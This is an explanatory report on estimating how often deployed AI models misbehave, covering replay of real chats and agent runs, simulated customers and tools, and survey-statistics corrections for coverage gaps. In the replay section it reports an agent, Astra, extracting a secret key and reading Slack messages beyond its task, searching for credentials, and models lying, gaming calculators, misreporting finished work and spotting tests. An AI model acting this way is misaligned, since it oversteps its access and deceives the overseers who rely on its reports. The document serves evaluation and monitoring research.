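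Suppose 30 of every 100,000 real replies from a new model contain a certain kind of lie. Replaying those conversations through the same model gives 15. Apart from chance, this twofold gap must come from the test environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. Replaying the old model's conversations through the new model gives 10. Both replays use the same environment, so the further 1.5-fold gap comes from the conversations. Together, the two errors make the forecast a third of the real rate. If the old conversations had given 30, the errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have matched the real rate.

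For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves users, and they have since fixed this. More recent conversations would therefore not have prevented the 21-fold error.

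Changes in users' conversations could still matter more in other comparisons. The GPT-5.2 conversations came from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March. These were two versions of the same chat product, and usage had little time to change in the few weeks between them.

Even so, for the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those periods, so users may not have caused all of that variation. The researchers had sampled from long periods to avoid depending on one season, but this result led them to suggest using only the most recent conversations.

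### How well do older public conversations work?

Outside researchers cannot get OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, while forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

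This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. Many ordinary chat requests have probably changed little, and a question asked in 2023 about a rash or a break-up could lead to much the same mistakes today.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, picked out six categories of behaviour that seemed closest to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's results. Errors in these were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. The poor results are unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

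The actual rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent-like tasks are much less common than in Codex. WildChat might predict a coding agent's behaviour even less accurately.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Petri, an automated audit that Anthropic built to look for serious misbehaviour, had tested 11 of these models and ranked them in almost the same order (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why such different tests agree. Both tests may mostly be detecting ordinary faults, such as overconfidence, and their agreement would then be weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models. Nobody can check whether WildChat predicts the actual rates of misbehaviour for other companies' models without those companies'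 private records.

### What do the recorded conversations leave out?

The main study's sampling frame was much narrower than all use of OpenAI's models. It covered only ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also left out conversations with attachments, which their software could not process.

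Some of these exclusions probably affect the results. A model can misquote a contract only when someone has given it one, often as an attachment. People may use temporary chats for subjects they do not want on record. API customers' own system prompts can also change how the model behaves.

The check after release cannot reveal this bias because it uses conversations from the same restricted group. Suppose a model misrepresents its work in 250 of every 100,000 covered replies and 750 of every 100,000 excluded ones, and that 40% of all replies are excluded. The overall rate is then 450 per 100,000. A forecast that exactly matched the covered rate would pass the check with no error, but it would underestimate the overall rate by a factor of 1.8, which is more than the median error in the study.

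Williams and colleagues write that the method largely turns coverage into a problem of sample size and audit quality. This is true for conversations that could have entered the sample. Replaying more of them makes an uncommon failure more likely to turn up, but a sample of consumer chats won't include Enterprise customers' requests, however large it is.

Sample size is also a serious limit. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Sampling more of the risky conversations could help, but only if the failure can occur in conversations that people have already had.

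### Why can't old conversations represent new abilities?

People seldom ask a model to do things it cannot do. Suppose a company is about to let its chat model send emails. The old conversations contain many requests to draft a message but hardly any to send one. By giving the new model an email tool during the replay, the company could learn whether it sends drafts that nobody asked it to send, but not whether it picks the right recipient when someone does ask.

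Better models also change what people request. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who asked for work that would take a skilled person more than a working day rose sharply between December 2025 and May 2026. A replay of December's requests would have contained few such jobs, so it would have tested a new model mostly on the smaller jobs that people gave its predecessor, however capable the new model was.

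Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works after a sudden change in what models can do. Their GPT-5.4 check was also too early to capture slow changes in use. It began a week after release and lasted two weeks, and many users might not yet have discovered what the new model could do by then.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Coding agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original run. A developer also cannot safely run an unreleased model on live systems, since it could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the agent's tools.

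Suppose an employee once asked an agent to find out why a program had stopped sending invoices. In the replay, the new agent tries to run the program's tests. The simulator has a copy of the code from that time, so it can run the tests and return the real results. The agent then requests the invoice service's error log. If the original agent requested the same log, the simulator can reuse the answer. Otherwise it generates a simulated log, guided by a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. The simulator has the least information when the new agent does something the original agent never tried, which is where a more capable model is most likely to differ.

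The researchers used about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees, replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.5. They showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of the same run and asked which was real. A judge that was guessing would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. The judge chose it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them.

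This shows that one model could not tell the two apart, after the researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. It doesn't show that the invented results were right. A plausible but false error log could lead an agent to do things it would never have done in real work. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better check, and replaying GPT-5.4's runs through GPT-5.4 gave rates close to the real ones. The simulation indicated more serious misbehaviour for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar-sized increase when it monitored employees' real use.

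OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks through both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one case, someone asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra did better overall, but the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

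All these runs came from OpenAI's staff, and the main study included only runs for which the complete state of the code was available. The Astra replay also required a conversation and workspace that OpenAI could reconstruct. The sample may therefore underrepresent work that depends heavily on outside services, since it may be harder to reconstruct. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about its internal use and warns that external use differs. The results provide little information about use by a beginner who gives an agent access to a folder of family documents.

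### Do models recognise the replay as a test?

A model may behave better than usual when a conversation looks like a test, or carelessly when the situation looks unreal. That would be measurement error, because the sample includes the right conversation but the model doesn't respond as it would to users. Replay should reduce the problem because real conversations lack the exam-like format of many tests.

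Replaying real conversations seems to have predicted GPT-5.2's behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of the model to judge whether a conversation was a test or real use. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in every traditional evaluation. Many of the real conversations mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

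The same study looked for signs of suspicion in the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. The model considered how someone might be grading or overseeing it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of traditional alignment tests. On every measure of suspicion, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

Later coding replays are less reassuring. OpenAI found signs that Astra suspected a test in 9.6% of its simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so the 9.6% may partly reflect a more suspicious model rather than a less realistic simulation. OpenAI therefore gives more weight to a head-to-head comparison, in which a judge took Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But that comparison doesn't measure whether Astra suspects a test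 during the task, which is the concern here.

OpenAI also repeated its comparison using only tasks on which neither model's output mentioned suspicion of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion does not explain its better result, though a model could suspect a test without writing that it did.

### What if the customers are simulated too?

Replay needs old conversations and normally stops after one reply. A language model can instead play the customer, so the conversation can continue and include requests that nobody has made before. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues tested this with customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank, in *Screen Before You Serve*, a November 2026 preprint.

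A simulator called Snowglobe created customers with different problems and ways of writing, then let them talk to an agent that handled questions about card deliveries. It also invented the results of the agent's tool calls, so that no test could cancel a real card. For each of four versions of the agent that Nubank had already used, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones. A judge model applied five checks to each conversation, such as whether the agent had handled a request for a new card properly. The average failure rates were:

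| Version | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the other two. Its estimate was almost exactly right for version 4 but 12 percentage points too high for version 2. The correlation between the two columns is 0.74, but with only four versions, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99. A simpler simulator, which used a general-purpose model without Snowglobe's planning, ranked the best version last, so the design of the simulated customers matters.

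The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words over the whole conversation compared with 19. About a quarter of real conversations contained only one customer message. An agent that does well with talkative customers may struggle with someone who types "card hasn't come" and leaves.

Simulated customers can try a new feature before anyone has used it, whereas replay needs records of past use. But the simulation still depends on assumptions about what customers will want. Snowglobe derives these from a description of the agent and its tools, and can also use past conversations. A problem missing from all these sources is unlikely to come up in the simulation, and even a simulation that includes every problem may include them in the wrong proportions.

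Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulation to decide which changes to test with real customers. For that, it only has to detect large differences between versions, and they do not claim that it reproduces real failure rates. They simulated conversations with five versions of a successor agent that handled a wider range of card problems. The best version made unnecessary transfers to human staff in 16.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first. In a live trial against the older card-delivery agent, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the successor. The two agents differed in many ways, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from using the simulation.

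The team then ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of open-weight models. The chosen model failed the check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use, so the team knew what to fix first. After further work on the prompt, the team tested the chosen model in a live trial. It raised the share of customers served without human involvement by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

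The simulator made up the results of tools that could change an account, so it could not show whether a real request for a new card would go through or how long it would take. Live trials could show this, but only for agents that the simulation had not rejected. Nubank's results therefore do not show whether the simulation wrongly rejected a better agent. Checking would require testing some of the rejected agents on real customers, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

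## Which survey methods can repair or bound the error?

Replayed conversations, simulated conversations and evaluation suites can all contain the right problems in the wrong proportions. Survey researchers have a standard correction for this. They also have ways to reach missing units, count them or bound the error from omitting them, but these methods need more data or stronger assumptions.

### Reweighting a test suite

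Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests on a model and knows how its customers divide their use.

| Setting | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 800 | 8 | 1% | 50% |
| API | 150 | 6 | 4% | 20% |
| Agents | 50 | 5 | 10% | 30% |

The raw failure rate is 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%, which would be correct if 80% of use were chat. Multiplying each setting's failure rate by its share of use gives 0.5% + 0.8% + 3.0% = 4.3%.

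The standard error of the new figure is about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 6.9%. The 50 agent tests account for 92% of the variance because each represents nearly ten times as much use as a chat test does.

Survey researchers call this *post-stratification*. The US Census Bureau (2025) does something similar in its largest household survey, adjusting the weights to match independent estimates of the population by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) applies the idea to AI. For its method to work, every kind of use that gets a weight must appear in the tests, and within each kind, the AI must fail the tests as often as it fails in real use. If the 50 agent tests are easier than the jobs people give to agents, 4.3% is too low.

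AI researchers have begun to use such weights. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different styles. Some rewrites failed, which could leave too many easy questions, so the study weighted the remaining questions to restore the original mix of difficulty. *PowerBench* (2026) measures bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power. It weights 24 models by how many requests each receives. One model gets 40% of the weight, and the resulting average is about as concentrated as one over 5.3 equally weighted models. The study repeats its analysis without that model, but keeps the original figures because real traffic is also uneven.

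### Moving the tests

Even an unlimited number of extra chat tests would lower the invented company's standard error only from 1.32 to 1.31 points. Moving tests to the other settings would lower it much more.

| How the company divides 1,000 tests | Chat | API | Agents | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1.32 |
| By share of use | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0.63 |
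| Neyman allocation | 278 | 219 | 503 | 0.57 |

Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper, assigns tests to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. For pass-or-fail tests with these failure rates, the standard deviations are about 10, 20 and 30 points. Agents therefore get half the tests, although they make up only 30% of use. If agent tests cost more than the others, the company should run somewhat fewer of them.

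The company doesn't know the failure rates before testing, so it can start with a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) checks ten outputs from each group and uses the results to allocate the remaining checks. If chat has a 1% failure rate, ten checks would probably find no failures, and a naive calculation would then allocate no more checks to chat. The study avoids this by adding half a success and half a failure to each group's pilot results.

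*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a small model to predict which questions will be informative for a larger one. On a benchmark of exam questions, this reduced the mean squared error to about 84% of the error from random selection, compared with 91% for allocating tests by group size alone. In the invented suite, most of the gain comes from matching the tests to usage, which doesn't require such predictions.

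### What if a setting has no tests?

Without the 50 agent tests, the company could divide the remaining weights by 0.7 so that they add up to one, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1.9%. But this assumes that agents fail as often as chat and API requests do on average, and nothing in the remaining data supports that.

Chat and API failures contribute 1.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Without the assumption, the failure rate for agents could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Agents make up 30% of usage, so they could add between 0 and 30 points. The overall rate therefore lies between 1.3% and 31.3%, apart from sampling error in the two tested settings. The width of this range equals the uncovered share of usage.

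Statisticians call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) makes the same point about treatment effects. With no observations and no restrictions on the unknown process, no estimator can narrow the full range of possible values. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) stresses that accepting a narrower range means accepting the assumptions behind it.

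The company might assume that agents fail at least as often as API requests, since they take more steps. That raises the lower end to 2.5%. If it also assumes that agents fail at most 20% of the time, the upper end falls to 7.3%. It could instead assume a limit on how quickly the failure rate rises with task length. For example, API tasks might take about 10 steps and agent tasks about 40. If every ten extra steps add at most 3 percentage points to the failure rate, agents fail at most 13% of the time and the overall rate is at most 5.2%.

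All these limits could be wrong, and the company couldn't tell from the chat and API results. Testing a few agent tasks is safer. If the company runs 20 randomly chosen agent tasks and two fail, it can be 95% confident that the agent failure rate is below about 28%. If it treats the chat and API rates as exact, it can be equally confident that the overall rate is below 9.8%, a third of the original upper limit.

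### Sampling from overlapping frames

When no single list covers a population, surveyors can sample from several. US telephone surveys did this by combining landline and mobile numbers, but many people had both, which gave them an extra chance of selection. *Segmented or Overlapping Dual Frame Samples in Telephone Surveys* (Boyle, Lewis and Tefft, 2010) describes two designs for handling this. A segmented survey drops anyone in the mobile sample who also has a landline, while an overlapping survey keeps them and adjusts for the extra chance.

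In one Pew Research Center survey, interviewers reached 300 people by landline and 1,202 by mobile phone. Of the mobile respondents, 845 had no landline, so up to 357 could have entered the survey through either sample. Pew had a financial reason to keep its landline sample, because it estimated that landline interviews cost roughly 30% to 50% less than mobile ones. AI companies have a similar incentive to keep testing chats, because agent runs cost more to test.

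Suppose that of every 100 people who use a model, 60 only chat, 15 only use agents and 25 do both. A list of chat users then has 85 names, and a list of agent users has 40. Over a month, 2% of the chat-only users, 6% of the agent-only users and 10% of those who do both have a serious failure, which is 4.6% of all users. Combining the lists counts the 25 people who do both twice and gives an estimate of 5.7%. Counting each of their two entries as half a person brings the estimate back to 4.6%.

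Lohr (2025) explains in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources* that the company can do this without matching names, as long as it knows whether each sampled person could also have come from the other list. A survey question such as "Have you used the coding agent this month?" might provide that information, though people who answer it wrongly will get the wrong weight.

Joining chat, API and agent logs would require more than this:

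- The company has to count the same unit in every log, such as users or whole pieces of work.
- The logs must cover the same period, and the company must apply the same definition of failure to each. Otherwise a difference in measurement could look like a difference between settings.
- Together, the logs must include the whole target population. Use that left no readable record, for privacy or other reasons, would still be missing. Lohr suggests that when a complete frame costs too much, it may be better to restrict the conclusion to the population that the combined frames do cover.

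Adding a large but biased source can make an estimate worse. Suppose a company has careful human grades for a random sample of 1,000 sessions from all use, and an automatic grader has scored every chat. Chats make up 80% of use. Under Lohr's simplifying assumptions, replacing the human grades for the sampled chats with the automatic grades for all chats increases the overall error if the grader's bias exceeds about 3.5% of a standard deviation, or 0.7 percentage points for a failure rate near 4%.

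### When better coverage brings more refusals

A wider sampling frame often adds people who are hard to persuade to take part. In *The Undercoverage-Nonresponse Tradeoff*, Eckman and Kreuter (2017) examine how the chance of being in the frame relates to the chance of responding. In one of their examples, a telephone survey of people over 65, an eligible man who doesn't want to take part may find it easier to say he is too young than to refuse. The surveyor then records an ineligible number instead of a refusal, so nonresponse becomes undercoverage.

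Extending a survey to users it missed can turn most of a coverage gap into a nonresponse gap. Suppose an AI company surveys its account holders, who make up 70% of the people who use its model, and half of them reply. It then adds the other 30%, who use the model through customers' apps, and 5% of them reply. Coverage rises from 70% to 100%, but the response rate falls from 50% to 36.5%. The share of all users who answer rises only from 35% to 36.5%, and app users make up just 4% of respondents.

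The wider frame is still an improvement, because the company knows how many people are missing and can contact them again or give the few replies more weight. A high response rate can mislead, because a company that excludes from its frame everyone who opts out of data collection could report a 100% response rate for those who remain.

### Coverage rates and recounts

Survey offices check their frames against outside counts. The Census Bureau divides its survey estimate by an independent estimate and calls the result a *coverage rate*. In 2006, the national rate for people in group quarters, such as student halls and nursing homes, was 76.2%. Part of the shortfall arose because the survey visited student housing all year, including the summer, when many students were away, while the independent figure counted students on 1 April. Correcting for this raises the rate to 81.8%. Since 2013, the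 bureau has not collected data in student housing from May to August.

An AI company could use its billing records to calculate how much of its usage the monitoring log covers, without access to the missing text. If customers paid for 20 million agent runs in a month and the log contains the text of 12 million, the coverage rate for agents is 60%. Both figures must describe the same month and use the same unit, or the rate will be wrong.

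A coverage rate near 100% can hide errors that cancel out. The Census Bureau (2022) estimated that the 2020 census count was 0.24% too low, which was not significantly different from zero. But the census undercounted Hispanic people by 4.99% and overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.64%. About 18.8 million people lacked a correct record, although imputed records compensated for some of them, and 1.6% of people in housing units had duplicate records. An AI log with 5% of runs missing and 5% duplicated would have a coverage rate of 100%.

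The census figures came from an independent survey after the count. *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how the Census Bureau matches people in that survey with census records to find who was in the census only, the survey only, or both. An AI company could similarly ask a random sample of customers to keep their own records of a week's agent runs. If the customers record 1,000 runs and the company's log contains 850 of them, the log covers about 85% of runs.

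This works only if taking part in the recount is unrelated to being in the log. Customers who refuse to let the company keep their data would probably refuse to take part in a recount too, which would make the 85% too high. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (Tam and Holmberg, 2026) simulated this problem with Australian census data. When people missed by the census were also less likely to answer the recount, estimates for some groups were badly biased. Including census nonresponse in the model of who answers the recount removed about 90% of the bias.

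### How many failures has nobody found?

The same matching method can estimate how many failures a red team has missed. Suppose Ana and Ben test a model separately. Ana finds 20 different failures. Ben finds 15, including 6 that Ana also found, so Ana found 40% of Ben's failures. If she also found 40% of all failures, there are 20/0.4 = 50 in total. They have found 29 between them, so about 21 remain.

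Ecologists call this *capture-recapture*, because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. A version by Chapman corrects for small numbers:

estimated total = (20 + 1) × (15 + 1)/(6 + 1) − 1 = 47

Researchers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after software inspections, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

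The estimate can be far too low when testers tend to find the same failures. Suppose there are 100 failures, 20 obvious and 80 obscure, and each of two testers finds 80% of the obvious ones and 5% of the obscure ones. Each will find about 20 failures, with about 13 in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 31. The testers have found 27, so they would conclude that about four remain when there are actually 73.

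If the testers divide the work instead, they share few discoveries and the estimate is too high. The study of the Lean formalization describes an earlier example, in which two programs extracted citations from the same text, one by looking for labels and the other by looking for names. Because an author needs only a label or a name, the programs had too few citations in common. The method also cannot account for failures that neither tester could reach. If Ana and Ben can use only the chat app, the estimated total of 47 covers only failures in chat.

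### Counting the actions missing from agents' logs

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied capture-recapture to monitoring. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly killing and restarting the software that delivered their logs. The logs could then be compared with the *end state*, the files, database rows and messages left when the agents finished.

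Suppose the logs contain 180 actions that are visible in the end state and 120 that are not, such as edits that the agent later undid. The end state also shows 12 actions that no log recorded. If the logs miss both kinds at the same rate, they should have missed 12 × 120/180 = 8 of the invisible kind. The estimated total is 180 + 120 + 12 + 8 = 320 actions.

In the main test, an average of 6.8% of the actions were missing from every log. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, and the typical estimate was off by about four actions out of more than 300. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, most apparently caused by the laptop running the tests. Counting all 23 as misses lowers the success rate to just under 90%, which is too low to show that the method meets the study's 90% standard.

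Without the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because both logs had lost records in the same outage. In a simulation where the logs lost invisible actions a fifth more often than visible ones, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly any wider. The method also failed when agents ran many actions through one script that the logs recorded as a single call. A company has to check the design of its logs for these problems, because the estimate will not show them.

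### The chance that the next failure is new

The total number of undiscovered failures matters less if most of them almost never happen. The *Good-Turing estimate* instead gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it as the fraction of observations whose kind has occurred exactly once.

Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts and finds 18 kinds of failure, of which 9 appeared once and 3 appeared twice. The chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind is about 9/200, or 4.5%. A related formula by Chao estimates the number of kinds still unseen as 9²/(2 × 3), or about 14. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the Chao estimate to study prompts, notes that the estimate tends to be too low and applies only to the sampling process that produced the data.

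The 4.5% therefore applies to another attempt by the same team, not to a customer's next session. It also depends on the attempts being independent. If testers repeat every successful attack to confirm it, no failure will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be zero however many failures they have missed.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, start from a random sample of the intended use and give a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. With an ordinary 95% bound, a developer who checks after every test and stops when the bound looks good will stop too early more than 5% of the time.

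A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified failures in the sessions, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. At first, a session had about a 15% chance of showing a new kind of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. Replacing most of the trusted failure labels with an automatic judge's labels reduced the trusted labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943, because the method had to allow for the judge's mistakes.

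Thousands of sessions therefore supported only a modest claim, which also depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. With 20 broad categories instead of 538, the agents would have stopped finding new kinds much sooner. The choice of categories also matters in *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which measures how much of a system's use falls in situations with too few examples. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, about 95% of the probability lay in clinical states with fewer than five examples, but merging similar states lowers that figure without adding any data.

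### Oversampling rare, severe uses

A company may want more information about a rare activity than a simple random sample can give. Suppose agents complete a million runs in a month, and 10,000 of them involve payments. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten payment runs. The company could instead sample 500 payment runs and 500 others.

| Type of run | Total | Sampled | Each sampled run stands for | Failures in sample | Estimated failures |
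|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Other | 990,000 | 500 | 1,980 | 5 | 9,900 |

The raw failure rate is 3%, which is too high because the sample heavily overrepresents payment runs. The *Horvitz-Thompson* estimator corrects for this by counting each failure as 1 divided by its run's chance of selection. The total is 10,400 failures in a million runs, or 1.04%. The company also estimates that 5% of payment runs fail, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, compared with 7 points if it had sampled only ten payment runs. However, oversampling payment runs raises the standard error of the overall rate from about 0.3 to 0.4 points.

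The correction needs every run to have a known chance of selection above zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it to test models that rarely fail, concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures. It also mixes in some ordinary inputs, so that no input becomes almost impossible to draw. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the weights can become enormous without that precaution. A failed run with a one-in-100,000 chance of selection would count as 100,000 failures if it were sampled and as none if it weren't.

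Some methods look for rare replies instead of rare requests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts its sampling budget towards partly written replies that seem likely to end in failure. This can greatly reduce the computation needed to estimate how often a given prompt leads to a dangerous answer. It does not help with prompts missing from the test suite.

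### How often should a company refresh its frame?

Suppose a test suite covers every kind of use on the day the company builds it. After that, established uses stay level, and total use grows at a monthly rate *g* because people find new ones. After *t* months, total use is (1 + g)ᵗ times its original size, so

uncovered share = 1 − 1/(1 + g)ᵗ

If the company will tolerate an uncovered share of *u*, it has to refresh the suite after

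t = −ln(1 − u)/ln(1 + g) months

| Monthly growth from new uses | Time to 10% uncovered | Time to 20% uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 10% | 1.1 months | 2.3 months |
| 30% | 0.4 months | 0.9 months |

If the frame already has a gap and established uses are growing too, the company can track the ratio of uncovered to covered use. A 10% gap is a ratio of 1 to 9, and a 20% gap is 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high. At the growth rates used earlier for chats and agent sessions, the ratio rises by about 13% a month, so a 10% gap grows to 20% in 6.8 months. Borri and colleagues found a faster rise on OpenRouter. At that year's average pace, the share of tokens missed by a frame without agents would have grown from 8.5% to 20% in a little over three months.

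The error the company can accept should determine how large an uncovered share it tolerates. By the bias formula, the error is the uncovered share multiplied by the gap in failure rates. If the company can accept an error of 0.5 percentage points, and new uses might fail 9 points more often than established ones, it can leave only 5.6% uncovered. With 10% monthly growth, the uncovered share reaches that limit in about 18 days.

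Writing new tests every 18 days may be unrealistic, but the company can update the usage weights from session counts much more often. It then needs new tests mainly when a new kind of use becomes common enough to matter, which recent traffic can help it spot. A product launch can change the growth rate overnight, so refreshing the suite when the measured uncovered share reaches the limit is safer than following a fixed schedule.

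### Secret usage shares

Outsiders usually don't know how a company's customers divide their use, and the company may treat the figures as a trade secret. Outsiders can still calculate a range for the overall failure rate. In the invented suite, suppose an outsider knows only that agents make up between 10% and 40% of use, and that chat and the API split the rest in the original ratio of 5 to 2. The overall failure rate is then between 2.7% and 5.1%, so the raw figure of 1.9% is too low.

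*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) similarly uses a set of possible targets. It reweights the results of 15 models on a benchmark with 57 subjects. The leading model scored 79.7% when every subject counted equally and 77.6% when science and technology counted more, but the models' ranking did not change. Someone who only wanted to choose the best of these models would not have needed the exact shares.

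The company can also do the weighting itself and publish only the result, or let an auditor check its usage shares privately. Lohr notes that organisations unwilling to release individual records may still be willing to share summary statistics. If the company published the failure rate for each setting, much as Gans recommends for types of task, customers could apply their own weights and the company would not have to reveal its usage shares.

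### Is frequency the wrong weight for catastrophic harm?

For decisions about harm, a company can multiply each use's share by its failure rate and by the damage a failure would cause, because frequency alone is the wrong weight. Pal and colleagues propose a similar risk-weighted version of their measure. In the payment example, suppose a failed payment run costs $1,000 on average and any other failure costs $10. Payment runs then account for about 5% of failures but 83% of the cost, which is a good reason to oversample them.

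This approach does not work for catastrophes. Suppose a failure would cost $10 billion, and 3,000 random runs contain no such failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but the expected loss could still be as high as $10 million per run. No feasible number of ordinary runs would lower that limit to an acceptable level. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

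A company therefore has to search for catastrophic failures directly and restrict what its agents can do, for example by requiring approval for large payments. It should report the results of that search separately from the usage-weighted failure rate. If the two were combined into a single average, millions of harmless chats could obscure a possible catastrophe, or a guess about how much harm it would do could outweigh everything the company has measured.
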